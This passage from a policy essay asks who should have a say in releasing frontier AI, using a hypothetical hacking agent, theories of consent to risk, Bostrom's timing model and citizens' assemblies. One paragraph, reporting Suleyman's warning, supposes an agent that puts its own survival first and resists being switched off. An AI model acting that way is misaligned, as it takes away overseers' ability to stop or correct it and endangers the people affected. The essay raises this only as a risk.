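Theorists disagree about what it means to be subject to a law. Some require coercion, the threat of force behind the law, while Goodin and Arrhenius start from whether a court could hold a person to it. Even then, a Swedish law that tells drivers to wear seat belts might apply only to people who drive, to everyone in Sweden on the condition that they drive, or, by the same reasoning, to everyone in the world on the condition that they drive in Sweden. Goodin and Arrhenius found that none of these readings quite matches existing electorates, though advocates like the principle partly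 because it seems to match them.

The principle fits a laboratory's release even less well, because a release is not a law. Customers have to accept the laboratory's terms of use and employees have to follow its instructions, but the clinic doesn't have to do either. Like the Scandinavians who received emissions from across the border, it is affected without being bound. Even when a government intervenes, it may bind very few people. The export controls that the US Commerce Department used in June 2026 bound Anthropic but only affected the customers who lost access.

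Some laws do bind the whole world. Goodin and Arrhenius cite the USA PATRIOT Act, which forbids anyone anywhere to give material support to terrorists. If a similar law banned using the hacking agent on American computers, the owner of the Nairobi clinic would be entitled to vote on it as a possible attacker, not as a possible victim.

A later article, *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024), concludes that the all-subjected principle may work best as part of the all-affected principle, which has to supplement it anyway. That seems right for AI, because being bound by a rule can seriously affect people, but so can losing a job or having their hospital lose its records.

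### Giving more say to people with more at stake

Even if almost everyone has some claim, the designers can still give some claims more weight. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that a person's vote should be weighted in proportion to how much the decision affects her compared with others. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to one person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, every proposal loses two to one, so each person loses on the one that matters most to her. With weighted votes, all three pass if each supporter's stake is greater than her two opponents' stakes combined.

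The case for this is that people should have as much control over their own lives as collective decisions allow. Angell and Huseby also draw on the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, who think "one person, one vote" is persuasive mainly when people have roughly equal stakes. When stakes are very unequal and everyone has equal power, people who hardly care can outvote the people most affected.

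Suppose that 1,000 clinics oppose general sale of the hacking agent and 30,000 prospective customers support it. With one vote each, the customers win. If votes are weighted by stake, and a clinic's stake is 50 and a customer's is one, the clinics win by 50,000 to 30,000. But if somebody decides that a customer's stake is two, the customers win again, by 60,000 to 50,000, so whoever scores the stakes largely decides the outcome.

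Lagerspetz argues that weighted voting assumes people already agree on what the issue is, whose interests it affects, how strongly, and how to balance them fairly, when most political arguments are about these questions. The history of weighted voting is also discouraging. Local elections in Sweden and Finland once gave each voter between one and 100 votes, depending on how much tax they paid. Defenders argued that people with more property had more at stake, and a laboratory's investors could say the same today.

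Angell and Huseby reply that a large sum of money is not necessarily a large stake. A billionaire with many investments may have less at stake in one decision than a small, poor community that would lose a site central to its way of life. They admit that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca prefer to give everybody the same total voting power and let people divide it among the decisions that affect them. A nurse in Nairobi with 100 points might put 10 toward the decision on the hacking agent and 60 toward the local health budget. This stops anyone from collecting extra votes, but a person facing two disasters has to split her points between them.

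A body with a dozen seats can avoid most of this arithmetic because it doesn't have to score individuals. It could reserve seats for groups that face severe or irreversible harm and consult groups with smaller stakes. Lagerspetz notes that universities, hospitals and firms often represent people as members of affected groups, without giving every individual equal power. The designers would still have to defend how they ranked the harms, but with a few broad judgements instead of thousands of individual scores.

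### Eight groups and one hacking agent

The table applies the three tests to a decision to sell the agent to anyone who pays. The last column concerns the laboratory's own rules, such as its terms of use.

| Group | Actually affected? | Possibly affected? | Bound by the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Yes, once they use it | Yes | Yes |
| Non-users | Some, if an attack disrupts a service they rely on | Yes | No |
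| Displaced workers, such as security testers | Yes, once employers replace them | Yes | No |
| Owners of attacked systems | Yes, but nobody can name them in advance | Yes | No |
| Foreigners | On the same terms as people at home | Yes | Only as customers or staff |
| Children | Yes, if an attack hits their school or hospital | Yes | Only if they hold an account |
| Future people | Yes, if the effects last long enough | Yes | Not yet |
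| AI systems | Only if they have interests of their own | Only if they could have such interests | They follow instructions but have no legal duties |

Customers are the only group that all three tests clearly include, and they already have some influence because they can stop paying. The owners of attacked systems could lose the most, but the laboratory's decisions do not bind them. Workers may be displaced long after the release. A security tester, for example, may lose her job a year later, when nobody is reviewing the release any more.

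The groups also overlap. The clinic, for example, is a foreign non-user that treats children and may own an attacked system. A body that gave each row a seat would count some people several times. Grouping people by the kind of harm they face would reduce this double counting and make it easier to find someone who understands that harm. Nationality greatly affects whether a foreigner can get a seat, even though it is irrelevant to the test of possible effects.

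Children have interests, but Lagerspetz's working version of the principle gives participation rights only to competent adults. The list of affected people can therefore include children who have no vote, and an adult has to speak for them.

It is harder to decide how to include future people. Lagerspetz argues that the all-affected principle does not cover them, because they cannot take part now or authorise anyone to act for them. Appointing someone to defend their interests might lead to better decisions, but it would not amount to participation. Arrhenius, writing in Bowman's collection, thinks their interests do entitle them to representation, by "guardian angels" who would vote on their behalf. He finds that this leads some versions of the principle to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare. On that view, a huge population with modest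 lives can be better than a smaller, happier one. A designer need not accept total utilitarianism, and could give a proxy, however chosen, the narrower job of opposing harms that later generations could not reverse, such as the permanent loss of control over a dangerous model.

### Whether AI systems belong on the list

The laboratory will also make decisions about the agent itself, such as how to train it, what work to give it and when to switch it off. These decisions matter to the agent only if it has interests.

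In Bowman's collection, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg find that neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle rules out AI systems simply because they are artificial. To qualify, a system would need to be both a patient, with interests that others ought to take into account, and an agent, capable of political action or judgement. They think it uncertain whether any AI system will ever meet both conditions. A model might meet only one, for example if it could argue very well about politics but felt nothing, or if it could suffer but not make a political judgement.

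Anthropic has said that it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether they matter for their own sake. On 8 October 2026 it announced a ban, effective 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them. The ban covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). If there is a real chance that the models have moral status, a rule against pointless cruelty is a reasonable precaution, since users give up very little.

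Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that he called protecting their welfare "very dangerous". He says that if developers tell models during training that their welfare matters, the models will become very hard to control. A hacking agent that had learned to put its own survival first might resist being switched off, with serious consequences for the clinic and everyone else listed in the table.

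These arguments are partly about different things, since Suleyman's warning concerns what developers teach a model and Anthropic's ban concerns what users may do to one. A company could forbid cruelty without training its models to demand protection, although it may be hard to keep the two apart if the models learn about the policy. Even if Suleyman were wrong about suffering, the warning about control would still be a reason for caution in training, but not a reason to ignore the models' interests.

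Neither position supports giving a model a vote today. The laboratory shapes its models' preferences and can run as many copies as it can afford, so votes for models could easily become extra votes for the laboratory. A body reviewing a release could instead ask for evidence about the model's welfare and leave the decision to people.

### Stakeholders whom companies identify and leave out

Companies usually call the people on such a list stakeholders, a term the management scholar R. Edward Freeman introduced to corporate strategy in 1984. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) describes a wide and a narrow definition. The wide one covers anyone who can affect a firm's pursuit of its purpose or be affected by it, while the narrow one covers only those whose support the firm needs to exist. The clinic is a stakeholder in the hacking agent only under the wide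 definition, which also includes a criminal who hopes to use the agent.

The same article separates primary stakeholders, whom a system clearly and directly affects, from secondary ones, whose relationship with it is indirect. The secondary group includes Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI, and Reddit moderators who closed more than 8,000 of the site's forums to the public in protest at its data deals with AI companies. No AI company had to consult these people, so they had to protest to get attention.

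Developers often know about the people a deployment affects and still leave them out. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares official guidance with commercial practice, using 56 documents from 29 organisations, a survey of 130 people who work on AI and interviews with ten of them. Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended involving stakeholders partly to rebalance decision-making power.

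In the survey, 32% of respondents said that their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved such people. So at least about two-thirds of those who saw an effect on non-users had not involved them. Similarly, 28% said that their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. Typical users had been involved by 58% of respondents.

The interviews suggest why. Eight of the ten interviewees described possible conflicts between commercial interests and what stakeholders might say. One recalled warning managers about serious risks to a vulnerable group, and said the managers cared only about the company's reputation. Nearly all said managers or a client set a system's goals, and none had worked out those goals with users or affected non-users. Most outsiders who took part tested prototypes or how easy a product was to use, after the main decisions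 had been made.

Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a service that pays research participants, and the other 31 through their own online networks. Each person answered most questions about one particular system. The sample was 82% male and 84% European, and about two-thirds of the systems were for use inside organisations, so the percentages may not hold for frontier laboratories. The researchers suspect that the survey attracted people already interested in involving stakeholders. If so, ordinary practice would be worse than these figures show.

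The survey also found no significant link between how much developers expected a system to affect a group and whether they involved that group. But only about 14 respondents had involved non-users and five had involved the public, so the survey could easily have missed a modest link. Still, the developers had already identified most of the people they left out. A better list would not have helped those people, who needed a rule requiring developers to involve them.

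### Rights-holders and the "Right to AI"

A rights-holder is someone to whom others owe a duty. A company may decide that a stakeholder's interest isn't worth the expense of protecting, but it cannot disregard a right for that reason alone. The clinic's patients, for example, may have a legal right to the privacy of their records, while a software firm that hoped to make money from the agent has only an interest in its release. Both are stakeholders, but using the same term for both makes it easier for a company to consult the software firm and claim that it has heard from the people affected.

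In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) propose a "Right to AI" that would let all individuals and communities affected by AI shape, criticise and govern it. They call this a "power right" to distinguish it from narrower rights, such as the right to get an explanation or contest a decision. They model it on the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre's "Right to the City", the idea that residents should shape a city together rather than leave it to planners and markets.

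They give four arguments for involving the public. Decisions that affect the public need its participation to be legitimate. Systems trained on large datasets can miss minority values. A few companies that control what people read and learn could narrow the range of ideas. The public also produced much of the data that the models learn from. By this last argument, people could also be listed because of what they contributed. A novelist whose books helped train the hacking agent would have a claim even if the agent never harmed her.

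Mushkani and colleagues divide participation into four tiers, in which people act only as consumers, advise a private company, rely on government regulation, or control the system themselves. In the top tier, citizens' assemblies might oversee deployment, while specialists would still handle technical details in fields such as aviation. Critics object that citizens lack expertise, that local bodies would produce conflicting rules, and that competition or the state could do the job better. Mushkani and colleagues answer that markets underserve people without money to spend, and that local participation can complement national regulation.

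The paper's nine examples support a more modest claim. In one, WeBuildAI, donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations designed an algorithm to distribute donations. When researchers ran it on past data, it directed more help to organisations in poorer areas than human staff had. This is good evidence that ordinary people can help design a system, but the participants all belonged to one donation network, so it was fairly clear whom to invite, whereas nobody has a list of the people a hacking agent might harm.

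Lagerspetz defends a weaker right that would be easier to extend to strangers. If an organisation's decision significantly affects someone's life, she normally has a right to be heard. Depending on the case, this could mean a right to information, consultation, complaint or appeal, and sometimes a right to make the organisation reconsider. For the clinic, it might mean a warning before the release and a way to object. A Right to AI would also give the clinic a share in deciding whether the laboratory could sell the agent.

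## Deciding what is owed to people who did not consent

A right to be heard is weaker than a right to refuse. When Tristan Harris complained that "we didn't consent" to the decisions of a few AI executives, he seemed to mean the stronger right, under which nobody may expose other people to serious danger without their agreement. Medicine roughly follows this rule, since a surgeon who expects an operation to lengthen a patient's life still needs the patient's permission. If the rule also covered deployment decisions, anyone whom the laboratory's hacking agent might harm, including the clinic in Nairobi, could forbid the laboratory to sell it.

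### Why a right to refuse every risk fails

In 1974, the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of killing someone violates her rights, given that killing her does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains why the answer cannot be "any chance at all". Driving through a town slightly raises the risk of death for everyone who lives there, so under that rule each resident could forbid all the others to drive.

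Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, adds that the vetoes would be mutual. One neighbour could stop another from driving, and the second could stop the first from heating with coal, because the smoke is unhealthy. The result would be "a society of stalemates". Flying would have to stop too, since parts occasionally fall off aircraft. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. The legal scholar Barbara Fried considers it a general problem, because almost no conduct is certain beforehand to harm anyone. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles that forbid trading one person's interests against another's "would rule out all action" if people applied them to ordinary life.

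*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to keep such a right from leading to paralysis. One is to ignore risks below a threshold, and the other is to allow risks but require compensation. It finds serious practical problems with both and concludes that paralysis seems fatal to the right unless someone can say where the threshold lies.

Nozick thought that the rights tradition could not draw such a line in a principled way, because it holds that stealing even a pin violates someone's rights. Regulators draw lines anyway. According to Hansson, the most common proposals for a tolerable risk of death are one in 100,000 and one in a million, and proposals above one in 10,000 are hard to find. These figures describe what people accept and don't show that they are right to accept it. But a 5% risk of death is 500 times even the one in 10,000 figure.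 The paralysis problem rules out an absolute right to refuse risks, but it does little to justify a laboratory in imposing risks on that scale.

### Paying for the risk

Nozick considered allowing risky acts if those who performed them compensated the people they harmed, or everyone they endangered. He doubted that this could work for every act, because people would live in fear of some acts even if they were sure of being compensated.

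What the payment is for also matters. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) discusses the philosopher Rahul Kumar's case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and loses an arm to falling debris. Ten million people who cannot benefit from flying live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury, so about ten of them will be hurt. Kumar would permit flying if airlines took due care and the injured had a claim to compensation.

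Suppose the right payment for an arm is $1 million. The airlines could pay $1 to each of the ten million people for bearing the risk, or $1 million to each of the ten or so people hit by debris. Both schemes cost about $10 million, but under the first, Jeb receives $1 for his arm. Endörfer calls this callous and argues that Jeb should receive full compensation for the harm he suffers, however unlikely it was.

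The laboratory could do something similar for the clinic by paying into a fund that repaired hacked systems and compensated patients. This would work best for losses that money can repair, such as a server that has to be replaced. Money can't make a stolen medical record private again or compensate a patient who has died. A promise of compensation also can't justify the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to pay or receive the money.

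Nozick also thought that people could owe compensation for preventing a risk. If a society forbids someone with epilepsy to drive because a seizure could hurt others, it should compensate that person for the disadvantage. By the same reasoning, a public that delays a model to protect itself may owe something to patients who would have benefited from an earlier release.

### What people would have agreed to

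Nobody can get consent from all eight billion people, so some philosophers ask what people would agree to under fair conditions. John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what position they would occupy in it. He argued that they would choose the society whose worst position was as good as possible. John Harsanyi imagined a similar choice, but assumed that each person had an equal chance of being anyone. He concluded that they would choose the society with the highest average welfare.

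The two rules can lead to opposite choices. For example, everybody in one society might have a welfare of 50, while in another 95% of people have 60 and 5% have zero. Harsanyi's choosers take the second society because its average is 57, while Rawls's take the first because nobody in it falls below 50. Hansson points out that philosophers have not found one rule for risk that everyone in the choosers' situation would adopt. If they did, the rule would settle the matter and the imaginary agreement would add little.

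The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also doubts that the exercise helps with risks in existing societies. People facing a real launch know roughly how old, how healthy and how comfortable they are, and they disagree partly because these circumstances differ.

### Twelve years left and sixty-two

Suppose, for illustration, that deployment carries a 5% chance of immediate death for everyone and otherwise lets everyone live somewhat longer. Someone who has L years left without deployment can expect 0.95 × (L + gain) years with it, where the gain is the extra years if all goes well. The two are equal when the gain is 0.05 × L ÷ 0.95, which is about 0.6 years for someone with 12 years left and about 3.3 years for someone with 62.

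| Years left | Gain that offsets a 5% risk | Highest risk worth taking for one extra year | Highest risk worth taking for a life of 1,400 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.6 years | 7.7% | 99% |
| 62 | 3.3 years | 1.6% | 96% |

If a successful launch adds two years to every life, the older person, with 12 years left, gains 1.3 expected years, and the younger one, with 62, loses 1.2. If half the population resembles each of them, Harsanyi's choosers, who don't know which they will be, would approve the launch because the average expected gain is slightly positive. The younger person would then be told that she had "agreed" to a gamble that was bad for her. Rawls's rule is no easier to apply. It could forbid the launch, because the worst outcome is to die at once, or favour it, because the person with 12 years left is worse off to begin with and stands to gain.

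The last column uses a figure from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which considers when people now alive should want AI far more capable than humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares launching such an AI to risky surgery for a fatal disease, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, because everyone alive will die anyway without some medical breakthrough. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. In this model, launching raises average life expectancy as long as the risk of annihilation is below 97%.

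With gains that large, both people in the table would accept a 5% risk, but they would still disagree about when to take it. In Bostrom's basic model of timing, the best delay in years is

(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, the model favours launching at once. Suppose that the risk is 5% and halves every year. With Bostrom's average of 40 years left, the best delay is about seven months. With 12 years left it is zero, and with 62 it is about 14 months. The older person is more likely to die while waiting for a safer launch.

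Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, would therefore favour a shorter delay.

The calculation assumes that the benefits will reach everyone, including patients in countries where few people can pay for new medicine. It also treats the 5% as known, though experts disagree about it and the laboratory may have produced the estimate. A doubled lifespan counts as twice as good, but Bostrom notes that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. Some of his later models allow for this caution, which lowers the acceptable risk but doesn't change the general conclusion. The calculation also leaves out that an old woman might put her grandchildren's safety ahead of her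 own extra years, and Bostrom deliberately omits future generations.

Averages can also hide who dies. Bostrom allows the risk figure to stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. Most people would call it a massacre if 97% of people were certain to die so that the rest could live for centuries, but on that reading the model treats this the same as a 97% chance that everybody dies.

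One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would cite the calculation as support for speeding up, although it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Someone defended it in reply as one component of a more complicated view. That is a fair use for it, and Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A body with seats for affected people could use the calculation to find where their interests diverge, but it would still have to ask them what they wanted.

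### Reasons that each person could accept

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. This test does not require people to forget who they are. Each person objects only on her own behalf, and small objections do not add up to a large one. In Endörfer's example, it would be wrong to kill Bob to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because none of the ten million has a complaint anywhere near as strong as his.

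Contractualists disagree about when to measure a complaint. On the ex ante view, they measure it before anyone knows who will be hurt. Jeb's complaint against air travel is then based on a one-in-a-million chance of losing an arm, and it is weaker than a traveller's complaint against a ban on flying. On the ex post view, they consider the person who will foreseeably lose an arm, whoever it turns out to be. That person's complaint outweighs any traveller's, so flying has to stop and the paralysis problem returns.

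In 2015, Johann Frick defended the ex ante view with a case that Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) sets out before criticising it. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death zero, the first vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the second 9.99. A parent thinking only of her own child would choose the second, and Frick argues that a government should choose it for all the children. It could then tell every family that it had done what was best for their child, given what anyone knew.

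Rüger finds this argument seductive but thinks it proves too much. In his counterexample, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the others. Someone must choose between letting the villain shoot at the weak box, which kills the person inside, and letting him shoot at the other 25, which disfigures their occupants and lowers their welfare from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists would save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected welfare of about 9.62 from the first choice and 9.52 from the second, so on Frick's view, the chooser should let the person in the weak box be killed. Rüger doesn't see why making the boxes opaque should make it right to let someone die. Scanlon first held the ex post view but later changed his mind, crediting Frick.

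Frick's argument about the vaccine works when everyone has the same odds and the gamble is good for each person separately, but a release of transformative AI could be a good gamble for some people and a bad one for others. If a launch with a 5% risk added only one year to each life, a person with 62 years left would lose more than two expected years, while a person with 12 left would gain about four months. The younger person could reasonably object, however many older people wanted the launch. The clinic could also object if the hacking agent put its patients at risk and did nothing for them. So even the more permissive version of contractualism requires the laboratory to consider each group separately and explain why its members should accept the risk.

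The stricter version can give little protection against a shared catastrophe. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable when at least one person is almost certain to suffer it, and he allows that ex post contractualists may discount harms that are not foreseeable. Falling debris that will hit about ten of the ten million people meets this condition, but a 5% chance that everyone dies together does not, because there is a 95% chance that nobody dies. A theory could therefore forbid air travel for the sake of ten people and still discount the complaint against a launch that might kill eight billion. Contractualists developed these tests mainly for accidents that happen to a few people at a time. Applying them to a single shared catastrophe requires an extra principle, most obviously a much lower limit on risks that nobody could escape or reverse.

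### Exchanging risks fairly

Hansson's own solution starts by presuming that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this right can give way when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but each gets to drive in return. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. Someone who never drives may still benefit from ambulances and deliveries.

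This explains why it can be wrong to impose a risk that does more good than harm overall. Hansson describes a polluting factory in Sweden that benefits the country on balance. Its neighbours bear all the harm to health but receive only a small part of the economic gain, so the net benefit to the country does not give them a reason to accept the factory.

The clinic in Nairobi is in much the same position as the factory's neighbours. The laboratory and its customers would make money from the hacking agent, while the clinic would face more attacks. But the laboratory could improve the exchange by using the agent to find the weaknesses in the clinic's server, paying for repairs, and not selling the agent until they were finished. The clinic might then be safer than before. Designers can ask of each group on their list what its members receive in return for this particular risk.

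The answer is harder for a risk of human extinction. Drivers can do roughly the same harm to one another, but nobody in Nairobi can impose a comparable danger on a laboratory in San Francisco. Wide access to medicine and a share of the profits would help, and might persuade many people that the risk was worth taking. But the laboratory should not decide whether its own offer is fair. Hansson observes that it matters morally whether someone who hopes to earn a fortune risks her own life or somebody else's.

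### Letting a legitimate institution decide

Societies allow driving without asking each pedestrian to consent to the risk. Legislatures set speed limits and license drivers, courts hear complaints, and voters can replace the legislators. People who dislike a rule have not agreed to it, but they had some part in choosing those who made it and can try to change it. This kind of political process seems the most workable substitute for individual consent, because it lets a society take some risks without leaving the choice to whoever profits from them.

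William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, proposes rules for such decisions in *Principles for the AGI Race*. The first is to seek as broad and legitimate an authority as the circumstances allow. Congress knew very little about the wartime project to build the atomic bomb, and Saunders argues that hiding such a project from the legislature needs an extremely good reason. He says that when the whole world is at risk, people outside the United States should ideally take part too, and the public should have a chance to debate the matter. At the very least, the decision should include people who have no money or power at stake.

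Laboratories may reply that they cannot consult widely without revealing secrets. Saunders accepts that this is sometimes true but wants evidence of a specific threat. Decision-makers can also ask about hypothetical cases in advance. A public body could decide in March what it would require of a model that could break into hospital computers, without knowing that a laboratory expected to have one by September.

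Another of Saunders's principles forbids imposing significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. A benefit 1.1 times the harm would not be enough, because the estimates could easily be wrong by more than that, but a benefit ten times the harm might be. Independent reviewers should check the case. Saunders would have accepted the first test of an atomic bomb because physicists had calculated, beyond reasonable doubt, that it would not ignite the atmosphere. He would have opposed the test if the evidence had been much weaker, and thinks that even a one-in-1,000 chance of ending the world would probably have been too high.

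Saunders expects laboratories to face a series of these decisions as their models improve. If each of 50 releases carried an independent one-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe, the combined risk would be almost 5%. A body that assessed each release separately could approve all 50 without noticing the combined risk, so whoever authorises releases should also track the cumulative risk.

Authorisation has its own weaknesses. A parliament can approve a danger that falls mainly on a minority, and the US Congress has no mandate from anyone in Nairobi. Voters can also approve something foolish. Townhall rightly argues that a vote can supply legitimacy without competence, which is a good reason to have specialists estimate the risk. But neither specialists nor chief executives have any special authority to say how much danger other people should accept for a longer life or a better job.

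### Arguments that nobody needs to ask

More than a billion people use AI. In a 2024 essay for Vox, the journalist Sigal Samuel disputed the argument that the public has consented to AI by using it. Consent usually means informed consent, she wrote, and many users know little about the downsides. Others use a technology because they would fall behind at work if they didn't. And someone who asks a chatbot for a shopping list hasn't agreed to an attempt to build a machine more capable than any human.

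The last point holds even for well-informed users who are under no pressure. A customer can accept a risk to herself, but she cannot accept one on behalf of the clinic, which has never bought anything from the laboratory.

Townhall makes a related argument about markets, which it calls a different form of democracy. It argues that buyers reveal what they want by what they pay for, even when they tell pollsters something else, so AI development already follows the public's wishes. Purchases do show that people find the products useful. They are much weaker evidence that people accept risks that fall on everyone, because a worried customer who cancels her subscription loses the chatbot and still faces the danger.

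Society never consented to farming or the industrial revolution, and many people are glad that both happened. Some conclude that collective consent to changes on this scale is impossible or meaningless. The comparison fits AI's overall effect on society better than it fits any one launch. Farming spread through countless separate choices over many generations, with no single decision to vote on, and AI may likewise change society through thousands of small deployments that nobody decides on together. But at a frontier laboratory, identifiable executives decide when to release a model. This supports public authority over the most dangerous releases more than a public vote on every product.

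Society has not always let inventors do as they please. Samuel points to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists organised a moratorium on certain genetic experiments, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons from orbit. She also observes that the printing press and the telegraph did not threaten to wipe out humanity. People had time to correct the mistakes they made with those inventions.

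Bostrom's point about delay is harder to answer. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and they did not choose the delay either. If a capable model could have saved some of them, a committee that held it back has affected them as seriously as a committee that released a dangerous model has affected its victims. Pauses can also do harm by pushing research to less careful countries or to the military, or by giving hardware time to improve, so that progress is more abrupt when it resumes.

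The surgery comparison supports this argument only up to a point. A patient with heart disease may reasonably choose a dangerous operation, but a surgeon may not perform it on a competent person who refuses. A decision to launch transformative AI applies to everyone, including people who refuse the risk. If the launch waits for their consent, some people who would have accepted the risk may die in the meantime. Neither launching nor waiting has everyone's consent, so neither can be justified just by calling it the default.

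Giving only medical researchers access can sometimes ease this conflict, because it helps some patients without a general release. Bostrom also thinks a pause is most useful between building a system and fully deploying it, because researchers can then test the system itself. In many of the models he describes, the best delay at that point is months or a few years. Affected people could therefore take part in the decision at this stage, when waiting is likely to improve safety the most.

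### Matching claims to powers

The case for a veto is strongest when a risk is severe and irreversible, nobody can opt out of it, and no payment could make up for it. A 5% chance of human extinction meets all these conditions, and so would releasing a model's weights if that gave anyone the means to start a pandemic. Giving each person at risk a veto would bring back the paralysis problem, so the veto should belong to an institution that represents them, with voting rules that set how many members it takes to use it.

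This institution also has to include people who would suffer from delay. Bostrom warns that if the people with influence over deployment are never very old or very sick, they may keep postponing a launch that would help those who are. Someone with 12 years left therefore has as good a claim to a voice as someone with 62 years left, but no claim to launch the model alone, since that would impose the gamble on the other person. Anyone who vetoes a launch should give reasons and a date for reconsidering the veto, because some patients cannot wait indefinitely.

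When a decision brings large gains to some people and large but recoverable losses to others, and a fair exchange is possible, the people who bear the risk should have real influence over the terms rather than a veto. Workers who may lose their jobs to a new model could bargain over how quickly it is deployed and over a share of the profits. The clinic could insist on repairs to its server before the hacking agent went on sale.

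People who suffer a loss that money can largely repair have a claim to compensation, even if the decision was right and they had a voice in it. Jeb's injury does not show that a society was wrong to allow flying, and a successful attack on the clinic would not by itself show that the laboratory was wrong to sell the agent. But neither Jeb nor the clinic should have to bear such a loss for everyone else's benefit. Showing who caused the loss and collecting the money are problems for legal remedies.

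An explanation alone is enough when the risk to each person is tiny, the harm is limited and the people exposed share in the benefits. A small update to a translation tool would normally qualify. The laboratory would still have to publish enough for outsiders to check that the risk was small, because people who have only the laboratory's word cannot know whether they should have asked for more.

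## Choosing who speaks for each group

If an institution holds a veto on behalf of the people at risk, someone has to serve on it and vote. The clinic in Nairobi and the thousands of other owners of vulnerable systems cannot attend every meeting about the hacking agent. Designers can fill a seat by election, appointment, nomination by an organised group, or sortition (drawing lots). They can also name a proxy for people who cannot speak for themselves.

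| Method | Who authorises the member | Who can remove them | Whom it tends to leave out | How outsiders can capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Voters in one country or district | The same voters, at the next election | Foreigners, children and small groups | Campaign money |
| Appointment of experts or trustees | The appointer | Usually the appointer | People without credentials or contacts | Choosing agreeable people, or offering them jobs later |
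| Nomination by unions, consumer bodies and the like | The group's members or leaders | The group | People who belong to no group | Funding the group, or deciding which groups to invite |
| Sortition | The law or body that set up the lottery | Usually nobody before the term ends, except for misconduct | People who ignore the invitation, and very small groups | Controlling the question, the quotas or the evidence |
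| Proxy | A parliament or government | Often the same parliament or government | Members of the group whose interests the proxy misjudges | Controlling the office's budget and powers |

### Elections, appointments and nominations

Elected officials have the clearest authority, because voters can replace them. But a senator who won on taxes and immigration has learned little about what voters think of an AI hacking agent, and people in Nairobi can't vote in that senator's elections. Appointees can be chosen because they understand the technology and have time to read the evidence, but they may feel they owe their seats to whoever chose them. Anthropic's founders, for example, helped choose the first trustees of the body that now elects most of the company's board. Limiting appointees to a single fixed term would help, since none of them would be hoping for reappointment.

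An organised group, such as a union of security testers, can ask its members what they want, pay someone to read a long safety report, and replace its nominee if she stops listening. The other methods mostly don't allow this. But freelance testers may have no union, and a consumer body is better suited to speaking for customers than for the clinic.

Research on AI projects suggests that groups with good connections get invited first. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how 37 projects recruited outsiders to help design or develop AI systems. Researchers or practitioners usually recruited them, most often through organisations, and tended to recruit people who would use the system or label its data. Many projects did not report important details of how they recruited people, so readers could not always tell who had chosen the participants.

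Kim and colleagues also interviewed five AI researchers, all of whom relied heavily on personal networks. One also made cold calls, because otherwise "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests". But cold calls often failed. A colleague of another interviewee emailed dozens of local nonprofits and did not get a single collaboration. A third regretted leaving out a group whose inclusion could have added years to the study, partly because it required ethics approval. The sample was very small, and the interviewers chose from researchers they already knew of, but the problem is familiar. A body that relies on nominations should publish which groups it invited, who chose them and which ones refused.

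### From 10,000 letters to one panel

In sortition, organisers first invite thousands of randomly chosen residents, so selection doesn't depend on anyone's contacts. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) puts average response rates at 2% to 5%, so 10,000 letters would bring in 200 to 500 volunteers. These volunteers are not a random sample, because they tend to be older and more educated than the population, according to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026).

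Organisers correct for this with quotas, which are upper and lower limits on the number of members with a given feature. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women, with further limits for age, education and region. A selection algorithm then picks a panel that meets all the quotas.

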